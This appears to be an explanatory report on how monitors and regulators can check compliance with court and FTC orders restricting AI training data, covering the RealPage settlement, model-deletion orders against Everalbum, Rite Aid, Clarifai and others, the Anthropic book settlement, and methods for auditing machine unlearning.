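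A monitor could check much of this by watching which databases the software reads when it prices a building. The training rules are harder to check, because RealPage would need the prohibited data only while training the model.

### What RealPage may train on

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) lets RealPage train models on competing landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from an active lease. A lease counts as active until the end date that the landlord or property manager entered.

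The judgment offers an alternative to checking the end date of every lease. If RealPage takes its data from a copy of a database made at least 16 months before it puts the model into use, none of the leases in that copy count as active. The government reasons that 12 months is the most common length for an American lease and only about 7% of leases are longer, so a 16-month delay excludes virtually all active ones. Some longer leases will still be active, but a monitor can check the date of one copy much more easily than the status of every lease in it.

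RealPage may use competitors' confidential rents only to train AI Supply II, and only if those rents meet the same age and lease conditions. The government allowed this exception because AI Supply II predicts how tenants respond to renewal offers, and the rents in those offers are not public.

The judgment also restricts how finely a model trained on competitors' confidential data can distinguish between places. The three existing models may identify differences between states but not between smaller areas, and no other model may distinguish between places within the country at all. The government considered the state-level exception safe because states tend to be larger than the local rental markets in its complaint. That reasoning is weaker for the District of Columbia, which the judgment defines as a state although it is only the centre of a larger metropolitan area.

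Removing the city column from the training data would not necessarily satisfy this rule, because a model might infer a building's location from other details, such as its tax rate or an unusual number of apartments. The judgment covers models that "can identify" finer geographic effects, so a monitor would need to test whether a model can predict the city from the remaining columns.

RealPage had to retrain any model that did not meet these conditions. It could keep collecting recent data, because it still needs each landlord's current figures to price that landlord's own apartments. A monitor who finds last week's leases on RealPage's servers has therefore not found a violation, though the same discovery could prove one under a deletion order.

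### The monitor's powers

The government chooses the monitor, subject to the court's approval. RealPage may propose three candidates, but the government can pick someone else, and RealPage may not oppose the request for an appointment. RealPage pays the monitor and any consultants the monitor hires. If it disputes a bill, it must put the money in escrow, and failing to pay promptly violates the judgment. These terms give RealPage much less influence than a company usually has under the Criminal Division's procedure.

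RealPage also has little room to resist the monitor's requests as Apple did. It can object only on the ground of malfeasance, and a disagreement about the scope of the job doesn't count. It must object in writing within 20 days or lose the right. The monitor can speak to the judge privately when necessary. Every year RealPage must tell its staff that they may disclose any information to the monitor without reprisal, and it may not retaliate against anyone who does. This protection could be particularly valuable for a training restriction, since an engineer may be the only person who knows that a training run used another dataset.

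RealPage must give the monitor full access to its records, facilities, and current and former staff, subject to legal privilege and reasonable protection for trade secrets and other confidential business information. The judgment also lists specific things the monitor may obtain, including the software's code, plain-language descriptions of what the code does, and documents showing how RealPage trains its models and whether it uses or shares confidential data.

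This list does not name the training data or the trained models themselves. The general right to see records should cover them, but RealPage might argue that a document describing the training is enough. The Justice Department could prevent this argument by writing the training tables and models into the monitor's annual work plan, since it has the final say over the plan and can require additions at any time. The department also has a separate right to inspect RealPage's records, which expressly include data.

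The more serious gap is that the judgment does not specifically require RealPage to save each model's training record. It does require the company to preserve material about the claims in the original lawsuit, but only as part of a duty to cooperate. That duty depends on RealPage settling with all the states that were suing it. According to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, some states were still pursuing their claims in September 2026, when they told the court that the federal settlement had not made those claims moot. That lawsuit presumably obliges RealPage to keep relevant evidence anyway, but evidence for an old dispute may not include everything a monitor needs to repeat a new training run.

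The monitor serves for three years from the date the first work plan is final, and the government can add up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years unless the court extends it, and the government may end it after four if it decides the judgment is no longer necessary or in the public interest. Even with the full extension, RealPage would have no monitor for at least two and a half of the seven years. The extra 18 months need not directly follow the first three years, so the government could return the monitor to RealPage later. This may be worthwhile because violations tend to rise again after monitors leave.

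The monitor reports to the government once a year. The public cannot see the reports, except through legal proceedings involving the government or where the law otherwise requires disclosure. But the government can use the monitor's findings in court, which the Microsoft judgment did not allow. It only has to show that a violation is more likely than not, and if it succeeds, RealPage must pay the cost of the investigation. The government can also sue over a violation for up to four years after the judgment expires.

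### What RealPage's own officers swear to

RealPage must also certify its compliance every year, but its antitrust compliance officer swears, under penalty of perjury, only that the company has taken "reasonable steps" to comply with the rule on the age of training data and active leases. An officer could truthfully sign this even if an engineer had used a forbidden table, as long as the company had sensible procedures to prevent it.

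RealPage's general counsel has to swear to a stronger statement, that the company has complied with all the rules on confidential data and on the software's features. This statement covers the training rules and is not limited to reasonable steps. But a lawyer cannot know from personal experience whether the company complied and would have to rely on what the engineers reported.

The judgment requires RealPage's compliance officer to audit certain software features twice a year, and to audit whether the company has removed borrowed data from buildings that have built up two years of their own. It doesn't direct anyone inside RealPage to audit the training data. Unless RealPage adds such an audit voluntarily, the general counsel may have to rely mostly on assurances from the people who did the training.

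### Checking the records in a training table

Suppose RealPage trains a new version of AI Supply II and puts it into use on 1 December 2026. The monitor asks for the training table, in which each row describes one lease. Five of the rows concern buildings that belong to competing landlords:

| Row | Age of the data | Lease end date | Where RealPage got the data | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
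| 1 | 20 months | 31 March 2026 | Current database | Yes |
| 2 | 10 months | 31 October 2026 | Current database | No, less than 12 months old |
| 3 | 14 months | 31 March 2027 | Current database | No, the lease is still active |
| 4 | 17 months | 31 March 2027 | Backup made 17 months earlier | Yes, under the 16-month rule |
| 5 | 24 months | 30 November 2025 | Typed in by a landlord about a rival's building | No, whatever its age |

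Rows 3 and 4 both describe leases with four months left to run, but RealPage may use only row 4, because it came from an old enough backup. RealPage may not use row 5 because a separate rule bars it from training on what one landlord enters about another landlord's building. The exception for older data does not apply to that rule.

A short program could check every row this way, but its results would be only as reliable as the dates and sources in the table. To test those, the monitor could compare a random sample of rows with the landlords' own records. If 1% of the rows had false dates, a sample of 300 would contain at least one about 95% of the time, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 5%. The monitor would also need to confirm when RealPage made the backup, for example from the storage system's logs.

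### Repeating the training run

RealPage could show the monitor a clean table but train the model on other data. To check, the monitor could run RealPage's training code on the table and compare the resulting model with the deployed one, copied directly from the system that serves customers.

Suppose a very simple version of AI Supply II predicts one number, the chance that a tenant will renew when the landlord raises the rent by more than 5%. The table contains 1,000 such offers, and 600 of the tenants renewed. Training on the table gives a prediction of 60%. If the deployed model also predicts 60%, that is consistent with RealPage's account.

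Now suppose RealPage also trained the deployed model on an undisclosed second table of 500 offers from the past six months, 450 of which led to renewals. The deployed model has learned from 1,050 renewals out of 1,500 offers and predicts 70%. The monitor's copy still predicts 60%, so the monitor knows that the disclosed table and code did not produce the deployed model. The cause could be an honest mistake, such as handing over an older version of the code, but RealPage would have to explain the difference.

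The check would fail if 300 of the 500 tenants in the second table had renewed, because both models would then predict 60%. Such a coincidence is much less likely in a real model, where many numbers would all have to match.

Randomness in training can also hide the use of a second table. The judgment's definition of training mentions random forests, a type of model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of simple questions about the data. The training program usually builds each tree from a random selection of rows, so two runs on the same table can produce slightly different models. Suppose the monitor repeats the run 20 times and gets predictions between 59% and 61%. If the second table contained 20 offers, of which tenants accepted 18, the deployed model would predict about 60.6%, which is within that range.

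RealPage can largely remove this problem by saving the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices. With the same seed, data, code and software versions, the monitor should be able to reproduce the model exactly, or at least closely enough to detect a difference of 0.6 percentage points.

Even an exact match would leave several ways to use the second table:

- RealPage could train 50 versions of the model on permitted data, test them all on last month's leases and release the most accurate one. The monitor could reproduce that version perfectly from the permitted table. But the judgment defines training as any process of analysing data to create or adjust a model to improve its predictions, which arguably includes this selection.
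- RealPage could use recent data to calculate a column in the permitted table, such as a score for how popular each building is. The dates of the leases would all be correct, so the monitor would need to trace how RealPage calculated every column.
- RealPage could leave the model alone and adjust its predictions afterwards using a formula fitted to recent data. To catch this, the monitor would have to read the code that turns the model's predictions into recommended rents, which the judgment allows.

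The monitor could look for a second table directly by examining logs of the files that the training computers opened and by asking the engineers which datasets they tested. Neither method is certain to work, since a company can disable logs or train on a computer it doesn't mention. But a monitor who uses both and also repeats the training run exactly would leave the company far fewer ways to cheat than one who only reads documents about training.

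RealPage's models should be small enough to retrain without much computing. Retraining would not be practical for the largest AI models, for which researchers have proposed proofs of training that need less computing. The judgment does not require RealPage's monitor to have technical expertise, so the government could choose a lawyer, whose consultants would then have to do most of the technical work.

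### Criticism of the settlement

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that favours strong antitrust enforcement, asked the government to appoint a monitor with the necessary expertise. It made the request in a detailed critique submitted in February 2026, during the public comment period the law requires for such settlements. David Fisher, who wrote the critique, told The Capitol Forum that the institute was looking at the settlement as an outsider to the litigation.

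Fisher's most worrying point is that RealPage could interpret a definition in the judgment in a way that lets it use rival landlords' data. The judgment restricts data from an "Unaffiliated Property", which has a different owner from the "Subject Property", a property for which the software recommends prices. Suppose two rival landlords, A and B, both use RealPage. When the software prices A's building, B's building should count as unaffiliated, and its data should be off limits. But the software also recommends prices for B's building, so RealPage could argue that both are Subject Properties and that the judgment restricts only data from landlords who don't use its software. This reading would also weaken the training rules, which rely on the same term.

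Fisher thinks other parts of the judgment support the stricter reading, and the government clearly adopts that reading in its explanation. The judgment also requires the court to interpret it in light of its purpose of restoring competition, and allows the court to punish violations of specific terms even if they are not "clear and unambiguous". RealPage would therefore struggle to defend the loose reading. But Fisher points out that the government considered the terms of its 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster clear, and still returned to court ten years later to clarify and strengthen them. A monitor would benefit from settling which reading applies in the first work plan, before choosing which data to check.

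Fisher also objects that RealPage may continue to use what landlords enter about their competitors, in training and at runtime. He appears to be wrong about training, since the judgment expressly prohibits it, as with row 5 above. His objection does apply at runtime, where the restriction covers other landlords' data but its definition excludes information about them that a customer typed in. A landlord could collect rivals' future vacancies and enter them into the software for its own pricing. Fisher acknowledges that sharing this information might itself break antitrust law, but doubts that the government could police it in every local market.

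Another criticism is that RealPage can make up for the limits on confidential data by adding recent, local information from public sources, such as the property website Zillow. A monitor could find that every confidential record was old enough even if the model still helped to raise rents. However, this workaround may be narrower than Fisher suggests. The geographic limit applies to any model trained on competitors' confidential data, and its wording seems to cover local effects that the model learned from public data as well. RealPage could avoid the limit by training a separate model on public data alone.

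Fisher's broadest objection is that landlords can coordinate without sharing data. If RealPage recommended a 20% increase to every landlord in a city, each could safely raise rents by 10%, knowing that its competitors had probably received the same advice. Checking the training data would not detect this. He therefore wants the government to track rents in the affected markets and reopen the case if they stay too high. The judgment gives the government five years to ask the court for further measures if it decides that the settlement has not fully fixed the problem.

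The government received eight comments on the settlement and continued to support it, according to the Department of Justice's *Response to Public Comments* (2026). Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026) reported on 1 May that the government had told the court the settlement fully resolves the concerns about landlords using RealPage's software to inflate rents. The government had earlier argued that old data raise little competitive concern and that settling avoided the cost and uncertainty of a trial. RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said the settlement was "necessary to provide certainty", according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

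The government has since proposed a simpler training rule for Willow Bridge, one of the property managers it sued. Under the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Willow Bridge could not train its own pricing software on any confidential data from outside companies, or pool rents or occupancy figures from buildings with different owners. This would be easier for a monitor to check than RealPage's rule, because even one row of confidential outside data would be a violation, whatever its date.

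Willow Bridge may still use RealPage's software. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge requires other software suppliers to certify that their products comply with the rules, but exempts RealPage's products once the RealPage judgment is in force. Willow Bridge will generally get its own monitor only if it uses an outside product without a required certification or if the court finds that it violated its judgment. Its compliance may therefore depend partly on how well RealPage is monitored.

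### The monitorship in December 2026

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the RealPage settlement in mid-May 2026. *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (MLex, 2026), published on 18 May, calls the approval final in its title but preliminary in its summary. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported the next day that the judge had signed off on the deal. In a separate class action, a court approved a settlement worth nearly $360 million for renters, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026), published on 3 November.

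By early December, there was no public sign that the court had appointed a monitor for RealPage or that anyone had written a report. The lack of a report doesn't necessarily mean the process is late. After an appointment, the monitor has 30 days to propose a work plan and RealPage has 14 days to comment. The first report is due six months after the government approves the plan. Even if the court had appointed someone on 18 May, the first report would not have been due until about the start of 2027. Because the reports are confidential, the public may not learn when the government receives one.

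The delay affects what the monitor can check. RealPage had to follow the settlement's terms while awaiting the judge's approval, and its deadline for retraining the models was 180 days after the court entered the Department of Justice's *Stipulation and Order*. The government filed that document on 24 November 2025, so the deadline fell in late May 2026 at the earliest. If RealPage met it around then, it retrained the models before any publicly known monitor was in place. Whoever takes the job will have to reconstruct those training runs from the records RealPage kept.

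## Orders to delete data and models: from Everalbum to Clarifai and Anthropic

RealPage had to retrain its models but could keep its data. In several privacy cases since 2019, the FTC has ordered companies to destroy both the data and the models they built with it. For proof of compliance, it has relied mainly on the companies' sworn statements, backed by its power to investigate.

### What the FTC told companies to destroy

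Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the older practice of making a wrongdoer hand over unlawful profits. The FTC first used it in the Cambridge Analytica case. In July 2019 the FTC accepted settlements that required Kogan and Nix to destroy the Facebook data and any algorithms derived from it, and that November it issued its *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica.

Everalbum, the developer of the Ever photo app, received its order in 2021. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-management programme for children and teenagers, received theirs in 2022. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports that they paid $1.5 million over alleged breaches of the children's privacy law. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in its shops, and the FTC alleged that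 it did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers. A federal judge entered the order against Rite Aid on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC's *Decision*.

| Company | Models to destroy | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part" from the Facebook data | Sworn statement within 30 days of the order taking effect |
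| Everalbum (2021) | Models "developed in whole or in part using" Ever users' biometric information | Sworn statement; 90 days to destroy the models |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Models "developed in whole or in part using" children's data from Kurbo | Sworn statement; 90 days to destroy the models |
| Rite Aid (2024) | "data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from customers' photos and videos | Yearly certification by the chief executive that the company is following the order |

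The WW terms come from *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), and Law360 quotes the Rite Aid definition.

Under all four definitions, a single prohibited record is enough to cover a model, but the definitions differ in how clearly they cover a model trained only on another model's outputs. The Everalbum and WW definitions may not cover such a model. Cambridge Analytica and Rite Aid would have had more trouble arguing that it was exempt, because their definitions cover models that originate or derive even partly from the prohibited data, and a model's outputs derive partly from the data that trained it.

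The Everalbum order was stricter about models than about data. The company could keep a user's face embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to compare faces, if the user agreed. But it had to destroy every model built with Ever users' biometric information, even if all those users had consented. This made the rule on models easier to check, since nobody had to match consent forms to training records.

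Rite Aid's order also dealt with data that had already left the company. The FTC announced that Rite Aid would have to direct third parties to delete the images and algorithms too. If a software supplier had trained its own product on the photos, restoring a model unaffected by them could be difficult and costly, according to Law360. Rite Aid may also have struggled to identify which third parties held the data. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had conducted many security assessments of its service providers orally and had no documents to support them, according to HIPAA Journal.

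The public doesn't know whether WW had any algorithms to destroy. JD Supra's *No Time to Weight and Watch* found no indication of which algorithms the order covered, if any. A company that never trained a model on the data could truthfully swear that none remained. According to Lathrop GPM's *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Disgorgement*, the FTC later put similar terms into settlements with Ring, which sells home security cameras, and Edmodo, an education platform.

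### What a sworn statement proves

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum gave the company 30 days to delete former users' photos and videos, and 90 days to delete the models and the face embeddings it could not keep. The company had to confirm each deletion to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

Everalbum could keep material that the law required it to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit, but it had to describe the material in detail, name the legal duty, and swear to its deletion within 30 days of the duty ending. The order did not require the company to describe what it destroyed, list the models, say where copies had been stored or explain how staff had looked for them. The FTC could have checked a list of models against, for instance, the products the company had advertised.

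A sworn statement of deletion exposes the signer to prosecution for lying, which gives them a reason to ask questions before signing. But perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an executive who believes every copy is gone commits no crime if an engineer has kept one on an old drive. A dishonest executive has little to fear unless someone is likely to check, as Facebook found when it collected assurances of deletion that it had no means of verifying.

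To check compliance, the FTC could demand further sworn reports and records from Everalbum on ten days' notice, interview any staff who agreed to talk, and have its own people pose as customers. Everalbum had to keep all records needed to demonstrate full compliance, generally for five years each, and the order runs for 20 years. But the order doesn't require the FTC to use these powers or anyone to publish the sworn statements.

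The FTC had more direct access at Cambridge Analytica. It could take computer equipment for copying, at its own expense, and demand the passwords, but only for material about the company's "role and assets". The order took effect 60 days after the FTC served it, and the company then had ten days to delete the data, so investigators had time to make copies first. The company was also bankrupt, and the British regulator had seized its equipment. For any data the regulator still held, the ten days would start only when the company got it back.

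Neither of these orders let an independent outsider inspect the deletion, and the WW order appears to have relied on the same kind of sworn statement as Everalbum's. Rite Aid had to hire outside assessors, but according to the FTC's announcement, their job was to assess the company's information security programme.

Destroying a model can also make it harder to recognise models derived from it. Everalbum could go on training face recognition models on users' photos if it first got their consent. Suppose it had started a new model from the old weights instead of random ones. An inspector could detect this by comparing the two sets of weights, but not after the company had destroyed the old set. Keeping only a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would let the inspector identify only an exact copy, because a single further step of training changes the weights and therefore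 the hash. A neutral party would have to hold a sealed copy of the old model, which the company could not use, until the inspection was over.

### Clarifai's deletion after twelve years

On 30 March 2026 the FTC filed a proposed settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). The agency alleged that OkCupid broke its privacy policy by passing users' photos, location data and demographic data to Clarifai, an AI company that makes facial recognition software. An OkCupid founder had invested in Clarifai, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice*.

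Clarifai received about 3 million photos in 2014. Global Dating Insights (2026) reports that OkCupid gave it the photos without a formal agreement or any restriction on their use, and that the FTC opened its investigation in 2019. OkCupid and Match admitted no wrongdoing and paid nothing, but they must not misrepresent their data practices in future.

The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. But Clarifai certified to the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), which cites a document seen by Reuters. On 16 April it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted the models trained on the photos.

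The certification came eight days after the settlement. That would be very fast for a search through twelve years of storage, though Clarifai may have started long before. Because the settlement was with OkCupid and Match, Clarifai doesn't appear to have taken on Everalbum's duties, such as keeping proof of compliance and producing records within ten days. If the FTC doubted the certification, it would probably have to open a new investigation.

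To check, an inspector would first need to know which photos to look for. OkCupid might still have some of them, but it may have deleted others as users left. The inspector could search Clarifai's disks for files with the same hashes as OkCupid's copies. This would miss any photo that Clarifai had resized or cropped, as developers commonly do before training, so the inspector would also need software that compares images by how they look. The search would have to cover the location and demographic data as well.

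Finding the models would be harder. Clarifai's storage might hold hundreds of old models, and only training records going back to 2014 would show which ones were trained on the photos. If the company didn't keep those records, it would have to rely on the memories of engineers, some of whom have probably left.

Derived models are the hardest problem. Suppose that Clarifai trained model A on the OkCupid photos in 2015. In 2018 its engineers built model B by training A further on photos they had licensed. In 2021 they used B to label ten million new photos, then trained model C on those labels. Clarifai could delete A and truthfully report that it had deleted the model trained on OkCupid's photos. B and C would remain, although neither one's own training set contained any OkCupid photos. Copies of A might also survive with customers who ran it on their own computers.

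There is no public evidence that Clarifai did any of this. But a face recognition model from around 2015 would be badly out of date by 2026, and the company would lose very little by deleting it. Any commercial value the photos still had for Clarifai would most likely be in later models that had inherited something from the early ones, and its reported statements give the least information about those later models.

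### Anthropic and the pirated books

The largest deletion requirement of this kind came from a private lawsuit. Andrea Bartz and other writers sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for downloading their books from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, two online collections of pirated books. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion plus interest, or roughly $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

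Anthropic must destroy the original files it downloaded from the two collections and "any copies that originate from the torrented copies". Courthouse News reported that the deadline was 30 days after the final judgment. The court entered judgment on the day it approved the settlement, so the deadline would have been 19 August 2026.

One exception is that Anthropic may keep files that it has a legal duty to preserve. This could matter for some time, because Anthropic may need the files as evidence in further lawsuits. Copyright owners validly withdrew 1,802 works from the settlement before the deadline and can still sue over them, as can the owners of books that were never on the settlement's list. *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*, on ClassAction.org, also mentions an exception for scanned copies, though a file that Anthropic made by scanning a printed book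 would not come from a pirated download anyway.

By early December 2026 there was no public confirmation that Anthropic had destroyed the files. It may still have met the deadline, because the approval order does not require it to announce the destruction or describe publicly what it has kept. The order requires much more reporting on the money. The authors' lawyers will not receive the last 10% of their fees until the parties file an account of how the settlement fund was distributed, including any problems. The court kept the power to enforce the settlement, so the authors could ask it to make Anthropic prove that it destroyed the files.

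The settlement's destruction clause does not cover Anthropic's models. In June 2025 William Alsup, then the judge in the case, ruled that training models on books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that Anthropic still had to answer for acquiring pirated copies. The clause follows the same division. One author objected to the settlement and asked for the deletion of Anthropic's models. Martínez-Olguín replied that this and similar requests went "beyond the scope of this Settlement and the remedies attainable thereunder".

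She also cited Anthropic's statement in the settlement that neither collection, "nor any portions of those datasets", had been in the training corpus of any of its commercially released large language models. In their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), the authors' lawyers call this a certification and list it among the benefits they won.

These lawyers had seen more evidence than outsiders usually do. Before the settlement, they inspected at least 3 terabytes of training data and took part in 20 depositions, according to Piracy Monitor's *Authors win piracy case against Anthropic AI*. At about one megabyte of plain text per book, 3 terabytes would hold about three million books. How strongly the inspection supports Anthropic's statement depends on which models were trained on that data. The lawyers also had an interest in presenting the settlement as a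 success, so their endorsement isn't the same as a monitor's.

The statement leaves out models that Anthropic did not release commercially. A developer could train an internal model on pirated books, have it write or grade training examples, and then train a commercial model on the results. The books would influence the commercial model without ever being in its training corpus. The Everalbum definition would require the developer to delete the internal model, but the Anthropic settlement would not require it to delete either one. Nothing in the approval order indicates that Anthropic trained models this way.

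If the statement turned out to be false, the authors would probably have to argue that Anthropic had broken the settlement, because they gave up their claims over copying and training up to 25 August 2025 for the books on the list. They kept their claims over anything the models produce and over Anthropic's later conduct, and the agreement gives Anthropic no licence to train on their books in future.

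### Whether destroying models is proportionate

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, an FTC commissioner who became acting chair in 2021, defended making companies destroy models. Weil, Gotshal & Manges' *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) quotes her as saying that the agency routinely makes companies give up "ill-gotten monetary gains" from deceptive marketing, and that the same principle can apply to data. Her fellow commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order an "important course correction". The JOLT Digest reports that he contrasted it with settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion but both kept their algorithms.

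Chopra's examples illustrate the main argument for the remedy, that a company can treat a fine as the price of a valuable model. The OkCupid case adds a second argument because, according to Global Dating Insights, the FTC had no authority to fine the company for that type of violation. If an agency can neither fine a company nor take away what it built, the company may face almost no penalty for breaking the rules.

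The usual objection is that these orders reach even models in which the prohibited data played a tiny part. Suppose one developer trains a face recognition model only on 10,000 unlawfully collected photos, and another trains one on 100 million photos, of which 10,000 were unlawfully collected. An order like Everalbum's would require both developers to destroy their models, although 99.99% of the second developer's data was lawful.

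Defenders can answer that the second developer keeps its lawful photos and can retrain on them, so it loses the money and time that one training run takes. This is a fair answer for a small model, but the penalty still depends on the size of the model rather than the seriousness of the violation. A developer of a very large model could lose an enormous sum over a few thousand photos, and its customers, who did nothing wrong, could lose a product they rely on. A court could reduce the harm to customers by letting the developer train a replacement before destroying the original.

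*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article, asks what makes a remedy suit a harm. It notes that the FTC first ordered companies to destroy models built on unlawfully collected data, and has since widened the remedy considerably. Rite Aid's case shows why the fit matters. The FTC's complaint was largely about how the company had used facial recognition, including its failure to test the software's accuracy. Besides requiring deletion, the order banned Rite Aid from using such systems for five years, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. The ban would have stopped the harm in its shops even if the models had survived. But Rite Aid was in bankruptcy, when a company's data and software can pass to a buyer. The ban might not have bound a buyer, whereas deleting the models would prevent their sale.

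Proportionality also affects how well a monitor could check compliance. A court could make the rule milder by sparing any model in which prohibited data made up less than, say, 1% of the training set. The monitor would then have to count all the data, prohibited and lawful, instead of looking for a single prohibited record. Yet the stricter rule gives developers more reason to hide evidence, because they could lose the whole model by admitting to one prohibited file. A court could instead let the developer keep the model and remove the data's influence through unlearning, if someone could test whether the unlearning had worked.

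## Testing whether a model has lost data or a capability

If a court lets a developer keep a model and unlearn the prohibited data, the court has to define successful unlearning. Researchers usually judge unlearning against retraining from scratch on only the permitted data. Exact unlearning produces a model that could just as easily have come from that retraining. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to get close to that result with much less computation.

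Retraining from scratch is the simplest form of exact unlearning. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes another form that takes less computation. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and combines the models' answers. To unlearn a photo, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it. This works only if the developer trained this way from the start, and the combined model may perform worse than one trained on all the data.

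### How close is close enough

Because training is partly random, a monitor judging an approximate method has to compare the range of models it could produce with the range that retraining could produce. The usual condition comes from privacy research. Let U be the unlearned model and R a model retrained without the prohibited data. For every set S of possible models,

Pr(U in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(R in S) + δ

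and the same must hold with U and R swapped. S can be any group of models, such as all those that recognise a particular face. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more often the unlearned model falls into that group than a retrained one would, and δ (delta) allows a small extra probability on top. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact, and no test of the model can do better than guessing.

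Suppose a monitor's test wrongly flags 5% of models that never saw the data, and δ is zero. With ε at 0.1, the test could flag at most 5.5% of unlearned models. The limit rises to about 14% with ε at 1 and about 95% with ε at 3, so a developer who promises a large ε guarantees very little.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, built a test that can show a claimed ε is false. They trained a small image classifier many times. In each run, they added a random half of a pool of candidate images to the training data, used an unlearning method to remove those images, then tried to tell from the final model which images they had added. If the unlearning had worked perfectly, they could only have guessed. They converted any success beyond guessing into a minimum value for ε.

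Two methods with mathematical guarantees had minimums for ε close to zero. Methods without guarantees often did far worse. One of them only continues training on the permitted data, in the hope that the model will forget the rest, and its ε was at least 81.5 when the researchers chose the images at random. The worst result, 142.5, came from a method whose published guarantee holds only under a mathematical condition that neural networks like this one don't meet, so a monitor would need to check that condition before accepting the guarantee.

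A low minimum doesn't prove that unlearning worked. For one of the guaranteed methods, the test still found a minimum of about zero when the researchers set the promised ε at 100,000, which amounts to no guarantee, so the test may have been too weak to detect a problem. Results also vary between models. One method scored 79.5 on images but only 0.17 on a model trained on Shakespeare. The test also examines a method rather than a particular finished model. For the methods without guarantees, the researchers used 50 rounds of training and unlearning to calibrate the test and ten more to run it, which would take far too much computation for a large language model. A monitor could do this only with a much smaller version, and would then have to assume that the method works equally well on the large one.

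### Why the final weights can't settle the question

These definitions compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, which usually doesn't exist because a developer that had retrained wouldn't need unlearning. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls such definitions "generally not auditable" for this reason and proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead.

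*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) raises the more basic objection that the same weights can arise with or without a given item, as when two permitted sales at $240,000 produced the same house-price model as the prohibited record. Something similar can happen in a neural network, because each training step depends on the average effect of a batch of examples, and a different batch can have almost the same effect. In experiments with a small model that classifies handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues found batches without a chosen image that reproduced a training step almost perfectly. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the originals by about 0.000001.

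If a definition of unlearning requires only that the final weights could have come from permitted data, a developer might satisfy it without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues argue that the training record has the same weakness, because a developer who holds the original record could in principle produce a plausible version that omits the prohibited item. They conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it used a particular unlearning procedure designed for outsiders to inspect.

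Later research suggests that false records are easier to catch than this implies. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much a training step varies when honestly repeated on different hardware. Known ways of falsifying a record left errors that were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a monitor who recomputes some of the steps and accepts only differences as small as the hardware causes would notice. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, show mathematically that as the monitor's tolerance gets smaller, the share of possible data that could stand in for the prohibited item approaches zero. Any substitute would probably look unlike ordinary training data, and a statistical check could reveal it.

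Both replies work only if the monitor has the intermediate weights and the data for each step. They also don't rule out a more sophisticated forgery, and Suliman and colleagues call for research into whether one is possible. Still, they strengthen the case for ordering developers to preserve their training records, since falsifying a complete record is much harder than making an unsupported claim about the final model.

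Some researchers want developers to produce proof of unlearning as they carry it out. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof designed to resist forged records. In *TrustErase* (2026), Hendrix, Russo and colleagues build a model in advance with a separate key for each category it may have to forget, and an authority can later check which key a released model uses. The researchers tested this only on small sets of images. The underlying weights also never change, so a developer who kept the other keys could switch the forgotten category back on. The method might satisfy a rule about what a product does, but hardly an order to destroy what the developer learned from the data.

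### Testing outputs and internal signals

A monitor who arrives years after training may find no usable record and have to test the model itself. Xue and colleagues divide the available tests into those that examine a model's answers and those that examine its internal workings. The tests need very different things from the developer:

| Test | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|
| Ask about the deleted data | Ordinary access to the model |
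| Membership inference, a statistical test for training data | The model's confidence scores, the deleted data and similar data the model never saw |
| Look for planted markers | Markers that someone added to the data before training |
| Compare internal signals | The old and new models, running where the monitor can read their intermediate calculations |
| Retrain on related facts | The weights, or a way to train a copy of the model |
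| Repeat the training | The full training record |

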